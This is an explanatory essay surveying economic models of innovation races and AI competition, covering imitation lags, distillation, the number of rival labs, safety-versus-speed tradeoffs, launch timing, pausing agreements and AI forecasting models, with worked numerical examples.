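Without copying, firms race hard when they are level, but the winner then rests for more than a year while the follower catches up. Moderate copying makes firms race less hard, but the shorter rest more than makes up for it. With very fast copying, the firms are nearly always level, but neither tries hard to get ahead because a lead lasts such a short time.

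In this example, the pace is highest when the lag is about seven months. That figure is based on invented profits and research costs, so it isn't an estimate of the best lag in AI. If research cost a quarter as much, the best lag would be half as long.

In the general model, leaders continue to innovate, though less intensively than level firms. Copying can still help, partly because both firms try to advance the frontier when they are level, but only the leader does when one is ahead. Aghion and colleagues find that a little copying usually raises growth, but that growth always falls towards zero as copying becomes extremely easy. If customers see the two products as nearly identical and innovations aren't very large, even a little copying may slow growth. AI may be close to this exception if the essay *Up the Stack* is right that selling access to models resembles textbook price competition.

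Catching up may also be harder for firms that are further behind. When Aghion and colleagues add this assumption to their model, followers do less research, while leaders and level firms do more to protect or gain a lead. Firms are then level less often, so copying is more likely to raise growth and price competition is more likely to lower it. In another version of the model, leaders can keep an innovation off the market to stop followers from studying it. Some do this when they are already more than one step ahead, but the main conclusions about growth don't change. An AI developer that used its best model only internally would be doing something similar.

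The model leaves out the funding effect. In the second row of the table, each level firm earns \$0.5 billion a year but spends about \$0.76 billion on research, because the model doesn't limit how long a firm can lose money in the hope of leading later. If investors set such a limit, strong price competition could slow research just when firms most wanted to escape it. Aghion and colleagues also assume that firms can hire as many workers as they want at the same wage. They expect competition to help less if the supply of workers is fixed, because firms trying to escape competition would push up the cost of research. A shortage of chips would have a similar effect on AI developers.

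### When the copier has ideas of its own

In the step-by-step model, the threat from a copier can be enough to help innovation. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, argue that copying can also help because the copier may find a next innovation that the original inventor would have missed.

They assume that innovations are *sequential*, so each builds on the last, and *complementary*, meaning that firms try different approaches. If one firm does research, it finds the next innovation with probability $p_1$. If both do, at least one finds it with probability $p_2$, where $p_1 < p_2 < 2p_1$. If nobody finds it, the sequence ends. The probabilities can also represent delay, with a higher probability meaning an earlier discovery.

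Suppose each innovation is worth $v$ and research costs nothing. A firm working alone expects to earn

$$\frac{p_1 v}{1-p_1}$$

from the whole sequence. If a rival copies each innovation and also looks for the next, each firm keeps a share $s$ of the value, at most half, and expects

$$\frac{s\,p_2 v}{1-p_2}$$

If $p_1$ is 0.6 and the firms' chances are independent, $p_2$ is 0.84. A firm alone expects 1.5 innovations, worth $1.5v$ to it. Two firms together expect 5.25 innovations, so a firm that gets half of their value expects about $2.6v$. The original inventor is better off with a competitor that copies it, as long as the inventor keeps more than about 29 percent of each innovation's value.

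The gain disappears if the firms' approaches are too similar. With $p_2$ at only 0.7, the two firms expect 2.3 innovations, and half of their value is about $1.2v$, less than the inventor would earn alone. Bessen and Maskin show that when each firm keeps half, the inventor gains from being copied if

$$p_2 > \frac{2p_1}{1+p_1}$$

In the example, $p_2$ has to exceed 0.75. AI developers that train similar models with similar methods may not meet this condition, even if each has many talented researchers.

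A copier may also decide to leave the research to its rival. Suppose that research costs $c$. With only one innovation to find, a follower that could copy the result would do its own research only if $s(p_2-p_1)v > c$. When each firm keeps half, this means the innovation has to be worth more than 8.3 times the research cost. In a sequence, research also preserves the chance of later innovations. Bessen and Maskin let research cost $c$ with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise, and find that a follower facing the cost will pay it if

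$$v > \frac{c\,\bigl(1-p_2+q(p_2-p_1)\bigr)}{s\,(p_2-p_1)}$$

If $q$ is one half, each innovation now has to be worth only 2.3 times the cost, so followers who expect many more innovations are much less likely to wait for others.

Bessen and Maskin compare free copying with broad patents, which let the first inventor block later improvements. The inventor could sell its rival a licence, but it doesn't know the rival's research costs. If it sets the fee low enough for a high-cost rival, it earns less from a low-cost one. If high-cost rivals are uncommon, the inventor charges a higher fee, and those rivals don't do the research. Patents can therefore encourage work on the first innovation while slowing those that follow. An AI developer that keeps a method secret could also block rivals' improvements, although they might rediscover the method.

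Bessen and Maskin cite American software as evidence. Courts strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the firms that obtained the most reduced their research spending relative to sales. This fits the sequential model, but many of those firms mainly made computers and electronics, so their spending may have fallen for reasons unrelated to software patents.

The argument for copying holds only if the inventor keeps some profit. Bessen and Maskin assume that a new competitor has to invest in specialised equipment or skills, or that copying takes time. If anyone could copy immediately for free, revenue would fall to zero and some protection would be essential. Their case for copying over patents also depends on highly valuable innovations being common enough. If most rivals have high research costs, a patent holder will set licence fees they can afford, so patents may work better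 than free copying.

Distillation could speed up progress in the step-by-step model by putting pressure on the leader, and in Bessen and Maskin's model by helping the follower find something new.

| Model | Effect of a shorter imitation lag on pace | Assumption that decides the sign |
|---|---|---|
| A single innovation, in Bessen and Maskin | Slower | The inventor gains nothing from later innovations |
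| *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* | Faster if it gives the follower a chance to lead; otherwise no effect | Whether a follower can overtake |
| *Racing with Uncertainty* and Grossman and Shapiro | Faster | Catching up during the race does not shrink the final prize |
| Step-by-step innovation, in Aghion and colleagues | Usually faster at first, then slower | Level firms push the frontier harder than a leader does, but only if a lead lasts long enough to be worth winning |
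| The same model with nearly identical products and moderate steps | Slower | Customers switch to whichever firm is even slightly better or cheaper |
| Sequential innovation, in Bessen and Maskin | Faster or slower | Copiers try different approaches, and the inventor keeps enough of the profit to continue |

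## How the number of rival labs changes speed in models of AI races

Most economic models of research races treat research as expensive but harmless. Models of AI races add the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, which gives developers a reason to hold back. Competition can then speed up progress by making developers less willing to wait, even if it doesn't raise the profit from a new model.

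*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) made an early version of this argument. In its model, developers race to build advanced AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The value of arriving first can weaken their reasons to be careful. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, this race is static, so developers can't watch and respond to one another's progress. A static model can show that rivalry leads developers to give up safety, but not how many months this saves them.

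### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed, so the industry's total speed rises even though each firm has fewer resources.

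A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose $n$ identical labs each spend a fraction $f$ of their resources on speed and the rest on safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe is proportional to its spending on safety. A lab that spends 1 percent more on speed raises its chance of winning by about $1 - 1/n$ percent, which is 0.5 percent with two labs and 0.75 percent with four. Its spending on safety falls by $f/(1-f)$ percent. The lab stops moving resources when these two percentages are equal, which gives

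$$f = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}$$

Two labs each spend 33 percent of their resources on speed, and four labs each spend 43 percent. The labs' combined resources are the same in both cases, so the industry spends 29 percent more on speed with four labs.

How much AI progress speeds up when labs cut safety work depends on how much they were devoting to it. Gan assumes that labs use 5 percent of their compute for safety and 50 percent for capability research. If they moved all the safety compute to capability research, progress that would have taken 18 months would take about 17.5. Labs could save more time by dropping precautions that take months rather than compute, such as long testing before they train a more powerful model.

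Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which achieving AGI has a negative expected value for a firm, but the firms race anyway. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI despite the risk. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

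Suppose that AGI would be worth $100 billion to the winner if it turned out well, that a catastrophe would cost every firm $150 billion, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent whoever wins. On average, the winner loses $25 billion. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue expects to lose $75 billion. If it stays in against two equal rivals, it has a one in three chance of winning a prize worth $50 billion on average, which reduces its expected loss to about $58 billion. All three firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by dropping out on its own.

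Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in this model. When there are few firms, they use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer, but above the critical number of firms, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. Competition can also change how much money firms have. If price competition reduced the whole industry's resources, firms would spend a larger fraction of what remained on speed, but AGI could still arrive later.

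The kind of competitor matters as well as the number. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety first could encourage private developers to be more cautious, even though it would add another competitor to the race.

### A race measured in months

Gan's model estimates the effect of competition in months. It covers a *takeoff period* that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. For a given amount of research compute, research is ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start, because AI does more of the work. A lab that uses half its compute for capability research takes 18 months to complete the period and makes half of its progress in the last three.

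If a lab uses a share $x$ of its compute for capability research throughout, its takeoff period of $T$ months satisfies

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}$$

The square root comes from diminishing returns. The left-hand side comes from compute growth, so even a lab that does very little research gets there eventually.

Labs have a reason to slow down because a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the value of all of them. Each month with a powerful AI adds some danger, and so does each step to a more powerful one. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger, and its findings build up over time. A month's delay therefore gives labs more safety knowledge at each later stage, but it also exposes them to existing AI for another month. If safety research taught them nothing, delay would only add danger, and no lab would slow down.

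Gan writes $V$ for the fall in total danger if every lab takes a month longer. Total danger is the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period, so when the risk is small, a fall of 0.01 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

A lab that survives the takeoff period keeps a company worth $B$, and one lab also wins a prize worth $\Pi$, such as commercial leadership. Arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to a rival's, by $e^{\kappa}$. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a lab a year ahead has 2.5 times its rival's odds.

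Suppose three labs are tied and one could finish a month sooner. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33.3 percent to about 35 percent. In the main scenario the prize is worth three times $B$, so the lab's expected payoff would rise by 2.5 percent. Getting the money a month earlier is worth another 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. One lab's delay reduces the industry's danger by only a third of $V$, because the other two carry on as before. The lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if a third of $V$ is at least 2.75 percent, which means $V$ must be at least 8.25 percent.

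With $N$ labs and a monthly interest rate $r$, the same reasoning gives

$$\frac{V}{N} = r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan calls the right-hand side the *hurdle*. For three labs it is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. A higher hurdle means a faster race, as long as delay reduces danger more when labs are doing more research.

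A common rule that set the same research share for every lab would have a much lower hurdle, equal to $r$, or 0.25 percent a month. The labs would all arrive together, so delay would not change any lab's chance of winning the prize, and the rule would reflect all the danger. A single lab without rivals would face the same hurdle.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period (months) |
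|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule, or one lab | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 |
| Five labs | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 |

In Gan's model, a race among four labs takes as long as a race among five because in both cases the labs put all their compute, except what they use for safety, into capability research. The labs know exactly when they will finish, unlike the firms in Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, so adding a lab changes the finish date only if it changes how much compute the other labs put into capability research.

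Unlike labs under a common rule, racing labs try to win the prize from one another and count only part of the danger they cause. Three labs would take 55 months if speed had no effect on who won the prize, and about 37 months if speed did affect it but each lab counted all the danger from its own research. The two effects multiply because a lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as though every gain from speed, including its better chance of the prize, were three times as large.

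In this model, progress is faster with more rival labs but slower if an early lead is worth little. The strength of a lead, $\kappa$, is lower if customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later. With three labs, halving $\kappa$ lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 29.4 months, while doubling it shortens the period to 14.6 months.

### If every lab published at once

Gan considers the extreme case in which a lead disappears immediately because every lab publishes all its findings about capability as soon as it makes them. The labs would then share one frontier, and research by any of them would move all of them forward.

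If one of three labs does slightly more research, all three arrive sooner by the same amount. The lab's chance of the prize therefore stays at one third, and it bears the full danger of the progress it causes. Its only gain is an earlier payoff. It faces the same choice as someone setting a common rule for all three, so it accepts delay whenever $V$ is at least $r$. The takeoff period rises from 18 to 69 months.

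Copying slows research in Gan's model for a different reason than in Aghion and colleagues' step-by-step model, where it ends a leader's profits sooner. In Gan's model, a lab's payoff doesn't include research costs, and the prize is equally large whether or not the labs publish. Publication only removes the reason to take risks to get ahead, so labs that didn't fear a catastrophe would not slow down at all.

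The labs might even speed up. Gan counts their shared research as the average of their contributions, so three labs that pool their findings learn no more than one lab would alone. If pooling added their contributions together instead, three labs with no reason to hold back would advance about 73 percent faster at any given level of capability.

Real open-weight models are also far from this ideal. Their developers may release models that are months behind their best internal ones, keep the training methods private, and face foreign rivals who use their findings without publishing their own. Each of these would restore some of the incentive to race. Race models that assume partial or delayed copying are therefore a better guide to the present industry.

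### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months for three labs is an assumption. Gan takes it, along with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at that speed, from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chooses $\kappa$ so that three labs would want to do this. The model's results are the comparisons with other numbers of labs and with a common rule.

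That comparison depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25 percent at full speed, and $\kappa$ is adjusted so that three labs still take 18 months, the takeoff would last about 48 months under a common rule instead of 69. Below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half their compute into research even if speed had no effect on the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although a takeoff at full speed should be more dangerous than the futures those researchers had in mind. If there were no danger, every lab would do as much research as it could, and the number of rivals would make no difference.

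The results also depend on how the danger changes when another lab joins. In the main scenario, the industry's total danger at a given research share is the same however many labs there are. A lab is responsible for half the danger when there are two labs and a quarter when there are four, so it takes less of the danger into account as others join. It seems more natural to assume that each lab adds its own danger, because a newcomer's experiments don't make the existing labs' experiments safer.

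Gan calculates the hurdle for that case too. It is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. It falls after three because each lab's chance of winning the prize shrinks while the value of the company it would keep anyway stays the same, so labs have less to gain from speed relative to what they could lose.

The results also depend on whether new labs add to the industry's total compute. In the main scenario each new lab brings its own, so a fourth lab increases the total by a third. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the firms instead divide a fixed pool. The following table applies both changes to Gan's equations, one at a time. The third column divides the compute of three labs equally among all the labs. The last column makes each lab's danger independent of the number of labs, and most of its values are estimates interpolated between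 published results.

| Labs | Main scenario (months) | Fixed total compute (months) | Fixed danger per lab (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 69 | 69 | 55 |
| Two | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| Three | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Four | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| Five | 15 | 17 | 20 |

If total compute is fixed, one or two labs would each have more chips but use a smaller share of them for research, so they would finish on the same date as before. Four or five labs would want to do more research than their chips allow, so dividing the chips further slows them down. If the danger per lab is fixed instead, the first rival makes a large difference and later ones make almost none. Another of Gan's calculations gives a similar result. If one of three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent and still finish in about 20 months.

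The large gap between one lab and two remains after both changes, but it depends on the single lab being very patient. In the main scenario, that lab would use 0.06 percent of its compute for research. It can wait because nothing in the model forces it to show progress to investors or customers. At the other extreme, four labs stop serving customers altogether, because the model includes no revenue for them to lose. A real developer that did this would soon struggle to pay for its chips.

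The funding effect is missing for the same reason. Every lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever it earns and however many competitors it has. If price competition among three labs cut their profits so much that their compute doubled only once a year, and they kept half of it on research, the takeoff period would last about 22.5 months instead of 18. That delay is longer than the time saved by adding a third lab when each lab's danger is fixed, but shorter than the time saved in the main scenario.

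The two models also differ in what labs give up to go faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, speed and safety use the same resources, so a rule that made firms spend more on safety would leave less for speed. In Gan's model, labs can instead take compute from serving customers. When all three labs have to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety rather than 5 percent, AI becomes less dangerous, so they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and their takeoff period shortens to about 16 months. Whether safety spending slows the frontier therefore depends partly on how much developers value using compute to serve customers.

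### When competition makes capability less profitable

In *Power Couple?*, a developer chooses a level of capability $x$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that the current approach to AI can achieve. Reaching level $x$ takes compute of $x^{1+\alpha}$, and the developer pays for the energy to run that compute. If $\alpha$ is 1, twice the capability takes four times the energy. The developer aims for the frontier if the amount customers will pay rises at least as fast as the energy required. If it rises more slowly, energy costs limit the level the developer chooses.

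Adding a second developer reduces profit margins and makes both developers more sensitive to the cost of energy. Suppose an improvement would cost a single developer $6 billion and bring in $10 billion in extra revenue. If a competitor's prices reduced the extra revenue to $5 billion, the developer wouldn't make the improvement. In a market twice as large, the improvement would bring each developer $10 billion even with the competition, and both would go ahead. *Power Couple?* similarly concludes that with enough demand, margins stay large enough for both developers to keep aiming for the frontier.

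This model covers a single period, so it concerns how far developers go rather than how fast. It still draws attention to the size of the prize, which Gan holds constant. Adding a third lab to two shortens the takeoff period from 27.7 to 18 months only if the prize stays the same size. If the third lab's arrival led to a price war that cut the prize by about 60 percent, three labs would take as long as two. With a larger cut, three labs would be slower than two.

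Fudenberg and Koh also model how far developers advance the technology, and find that two rivals always take it at least as far as a monopolist would. In their model, the only downside of advancing is added danger. Firms spend no money on it, so lower profit margins don't make progress unaffordable, as they can when a developer has to pay for energy and chips.

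## Copying, waiting and pausing in models of AI competition

In most models of AI races, a developer chooses only how hard to work on its own research. A real developer can also train on a rival's outputs, let a rival launch first and learn from what happens, or slow down in the hope that its rivals will do the same.

### Copying a better model

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe an incumbent with a leading model and a competitor that enters the market by distilling it. The incumbent has already settled its model's quality, $q_1$, and its price per token. The competitor chooses its own price and the number of tokens, $n$, that it buys from the incumbent to train on. Its model then has quality

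$$q_2 = q_{max} - \frac{k}{n^t}$$

where $k$ and $t$ describe how efficiently it learns. More tokens always help, but each adds less than the one before. Sen and colleagues assume that $q_{max}$ is below $q_1$, since a model trained only on another's answers can't learn more than the original contains. The best model on offer therefore stays the same when the copier arrives. The average quality of the models on sale rises, because distillation gives the copier cheaper or better training data than it could get elsewhere.

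The incumbent never improves its best model either, because that model's quality is fixed. The only product it can release in response is a second, smaller model. If this is as good as the copy and slightly cheaper, it takes all the copier's customers. The incumbent profits if the copier's revenue is larger than the cost of the release. Copying can therefore lead to more releases without any advance at the frontier.

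The model leaves out research, but its assumptions about customers help show how copying might affect the incentive to do research. Suppose the incumbent's AI model has a quality of 100, and the most that each customer would pay for it is spread evenly between nothing and \$100 a month. With no competitor, the incumbent charges \$50, sells to half of the customers and collects \$2,500 a month from every 100 potential customers. A copier with an AI model of quality 80 could then take all of the incumbent's customers by charging just under \$30. If the incumbent sets its price first and expects the copier to respond, it does best to charge about \$17. It keeps the half of customers willing to pay the most, but its revenue falls to \$833.

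Now suppose the incumbent can raise its model's quality to 120. (For simplicity, the example ignores the cost of running the models and the copier's payments for tokens.)

| | Monthly revenue at quality 100 | Monthly revenue at quality 120 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copier | $2,500 | $3,000 | $500 |
| The copy stays at quality 80 | $833 | $1,500 | $667 |
| The copier also improves, to quality 96 | $833 | $1,000 | $167 |

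An incumbent that faces a copier gains more from improving its model than one that doesn't, but only until the copier catches up. If each model sells for 12 months, copying strengthens the incumbent's incentive to improve when the copier takes more than eight months to update its model, and weakens it otherwise. In either case, the incumbent has much less revenue to spend on research than it would without a copier.

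Sen and colleagues also show that if heavier distillation is more likely to be detected, a large enough fine stops it completely. The incumbent is then as secure as it would be without a copier. In this example, the fine would speed up research if copiers are quick and slow it down if they are slow.

Rivals can learn more from a developer's published methods than from distilling its models. They can build on those methods and overtake the developer, so research across the industry may speed up at first. But publishing also leaves the developer with less to gain from being first, which is why the labs in Gan's model slow down when they publish everything at once. Publication also keeps the gap between developers smaller, which makes later races closer.

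### Waiting for a rival to launch first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when developers launch a technology they have already built but that may be unsafe. A developer can launch it in the first of two periods and find out from experience whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to launch. If a launch goes badly, the developer pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product.

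Suppose a developer has no rivals and its system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns it \$1 billion in each period, and an unsafe one costs it \$4.5 billion. An immediate launch loses \$0.1 billion on average in the first period and earns \$0.8 billion in the second. If private testing always reveals whether the system is safe, the developer waits, because it avoids the first-period loss and still earns \$0.8 billion in the second. If tests caught only half of the unsafe systems, it would launch immediately, because it would learn more from customers than from testing.

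With two developers, launching first also wins customers. Suppose each developer has an independent 20 percent chance of having an unsafe system, and one that launches early keeps 70 percent of the second-period market, instead of half, if both systems turn out to be safe. Both are safe 64 percent of the time, so a developer that launches early gains about \$0.13 billion on average in the second period. This is more than the \$0.1 billion loss, so both launch early, although both would earn more if they waited. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

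If an early launch secures 60 percent of the market, it gains only \$0.064 billion, and neither developer wants to go first. But if a developer expects its rival to launch early, waiting would cost it \$0.064 billion in lost customers. Launching early too would mean an expected loss of \$0.05 billion, because the two would share the first-period market. Both may therefore launch early simply because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues compare this to the "fear of missing out" that people often blame for the AI investment boom.

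Competition can also delay a launch. If two developers' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, a developer that waits will learn from its rival's launch whether its own system is safe. When private tests are unreliable, this information may be worth more than the customers it loses by launching late. Sometimes only one developer launches early, and sometimes neither does, even though their combined profit would be highest if both launched at once. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, early launches are most likely when risk is low, free-riding becomes a problem when it is higher, and developers would wait even if they cooperated when it is very high.

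These results are about when customers get AI systems that already exist, so an early launch doesn't itself advance the frontier. It could still affect later progress by bringing in revenue and user data, or by taking chips away from research, but the model includes none of these effects.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop. A firm that stops can't start again. Every advance by the leader carries some chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

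A firm keeps advancing as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing a disaster. Two rivals go at least as far as a monopolist because a rival's progress usually raises the percentage gain from each step. In one example, better technology reduces the cost of making a product that both firms sell. A firm whose rival never improved would stop after cutting its costs by 40 percent. When the rival has also cut its costs, prices and profits are lower, so the same saving raises profits by a larger percentage. The two rivals may therefore continue until they have cut costs by 44 percent, which takes them about 15 percent longer.

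That second figure is an upper limit, the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival never advanced any further. If both firms reach it and one stops, the other sees this and stops too, because it has nothing to gain from going on alone. Since each firm can foresee that the other will follow, neither has a reason to continue past the limit.

The limit can fail if firms can't immediately see that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then loses customers to a rival that is still advancing, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If noticing takes too long, both firms may race until disaster strikes. In a numerical example where racing causes a disaster after one period on average, this can happen only if firms take more than 15 periods on average to notice. Distrust is a greater obstacle. If firms take two periods to notice, and each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent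 chance that its rival would ever stop, both race forever.

In this model, a secure firm stops sooner than rivals would, or at the same point, but it moves at the same speed until then. The result also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If the most advanced technology remained dangerous after firms stopped, they would compare the gain from another step with the *increase* in danger, so even a severe risk would not stop them if it stayed constant.

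### Slowing down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down, pause and resume. Each firm's capability rises at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a speed $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Disaster is possible only while the leader's capability is ahead of safety research. Two firms *pace* if they both advance at speed $g$.

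A firm with capability $A_i$ earns a profit proportional to $e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$ when its rival has capability $A_j$. At full speed, a firm's own progress adds $\alpha$ to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's progress subtracts $\beta$. If two equally capable firms race, both their profits grow at rate $\alpha-\beta$. If they pace, the rate is $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but there is no danger.

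Suppose that racing brings a constant risk of disaster, $\lambda$ a year, and future profits lose value at interest rate $r$. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing forever is worth $P$ and racing forever is worth $R$:

$$P = \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-(\alpha-\beta)}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. This requires

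$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The left-hand side is the danger that both firms avoid by slowing down, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. In the full model, the danger increases as capability gets further ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh therefore use an *effective hazard*, the constant risk at which racing would be worth the same as it is under the rising risk.

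If each period lasts ten years, one of their numerical examples has an interest rate of 30 percent a year, with $\alpha$ at 20 percent, $\beta$ at 10 percent and $g$ at one half. Profits grow by 10 percent a year if the firms race and by 5 percent if they pace, so the firms prefer to pace if the effective hazard is at least 5 percent a year. The hazard in the example is 9 percent, so pacing is worth 4.0 years of current profit and racing is worth 3.4.

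This doesn't guarantee that they will pace, because neither firm can choose for both. A firm that slows down while its rival continues at full speed still suffers from all of the rival's progress. By slowing down, the firm also gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of its own profit growth, or 10 percentage points a year, so it slows down whatever its rival does only if the effective hazard is above 10 percent.

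| Effective hazard | What level firms prefer | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both racing | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Both pacing | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Both pacing | Pacing, but not racing whatever the rival does |

Between 5 and 10 percent, the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Stronger rivalry widens this range. As $\beta$ rises towards $\alpha$, firms mostly take profits from each other, so they gain little from racing together and would prefer to pace even if the danger were slight. But $\beta$ doesn't affect the upper cutoff, so each firm still has the same reason to race against a rival that won't slow down.

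A leader may also slow down while its follower keeps racing. Suppose the leader is level with safety research and the follower could catch up in two years if the leader paced. If the follower would also pace once it caught up, slowing down is worth 3.7 years of current profit to the leader, compared with 3.4 for racing. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safer future. If the follower would keep racing after catching up, slowing down would be worth slightly less than racing, so the leader would race. A leader that starts slightly ahead of safety research may stop completely until safety catches up, but one that is too far ahead keeps racing because the wait would be long and dangerous.

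A larger lead makes a leader less willing to slow down, because the follower would take longer to catch up and the leader would have to wait longer for the two to pace together. With a constant 9 percent hazard, the leader keeps racing if the follower would need more than about six years to catch up. If the follower could never catch up, the leader would slow down only if the hazard were above the 10 percent cutoff.

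The same cutoff applies to a monopolist when the hazard is constant. Pacing would reduce a monopolist's profit growth from 20 to 10 percent a year, whereas two level firms would lose only 5 percentage points by slowing down together, because part of each firm's gain from racing comes at the other's expense. With a hazard of 9 percent, a monopolist would race, while two rivals might agree, without a formal contract, to advance half as fast, so the frontier would move faster without competition.

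This is the opposite of Gan's model, where a single lab is by far the slowest because it loses only a little interest by waiting. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, higher capability brings higher profits throughout, so even a monopolist loses a lot by waiting. The result also differs from that of *Racing to Ruin* because firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can resume racing if a rival breaks an understanding to go slow, and this threat can keep both slow.

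Faster safety research makes firms more likely to pace and slows them less when they do. If $g$ were 0.8, the cutoffs would be 2 and 4 percent a year (again with a constant hazard), and firms that paced would advance at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50. The model assumes that this speed is fixed and that development costs nothing, so firms can't run out of money while racing or save any by pausing.

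### Progress that rivals can't see

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has a version with a fixed deployment lag, $L$, in which an AI model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of $(1-g)L$. If the rival then also races at full speed, the lead never shrinks. The threat of a renewed race therefore deters cheating less when the lag is long.

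With the same interest rate and profit figures and a constant hazard, the model's equations give the longest lag at which level firms can keep pacing:

| Hazard from racing | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

A lag of a few months would matter only if the danger were just large enough for firms to prefer pacing. Real developers might be less patient or disagree about the danger, and either could make a short lag matter more. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal models, because a rival could then respond to a secret acceleration before deployment. Secrecy helps a developer that wants to race, because its rivals may keep to a slower pace for months after it speeds up.

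## How AI forecasts treat competition and investment

Models of AI races usually assume that developers can pay for their research. Forecasting models treat resources in more detail, estimating how fast compute, research staff and algorithms will grow or improve and then calculating when AI will reach a given capability. Competition could change all of these inputs, but forecasters did not design the leading models to study its effects.

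Many of the models combine chips and methods into *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer doubles its training compute and finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

### Where the forecasts get their compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's model, which follows a single "AGI project". AI first automates the project's coding, then learns to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The model starts from the trend in AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. It then adjusts the trend for AI's growing help with research and for a possible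 slowdown in compute, staff and other inputs.

Because the model follows one project, competition can affect the forecast only by changing that project's inputs. Someone who expects weak moats to reduce investment can assume slower growth in compute, but has to estimate the size of the slowdown outside the model.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has published a simpler version of the same model. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, so its forecast of compute growth does not depend on developers' profits.

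Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model divides software and hardware research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the model for this moves the median forecast up to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Competition could therefore shift the forecast by years if it strongly affected progress in either compute or algorithms.

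Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), by contrast, combines a model of AI development with a model of economic growth and calculates how much to invest as part of the simulation. Investment can therefore respond to what AI is worth, although rapid changes in investment are costly. GATE thus includes the funding effect, but none of its main components models competition between developers.

Davidson's model and GATE also simplify how ideas spread, because each has a single level of software efficiency. That level could represent one developer that keeps its methods secret or an industry in which every method spreads immediately. Neither model can show what happens when a rival learns a method, say, four months late.

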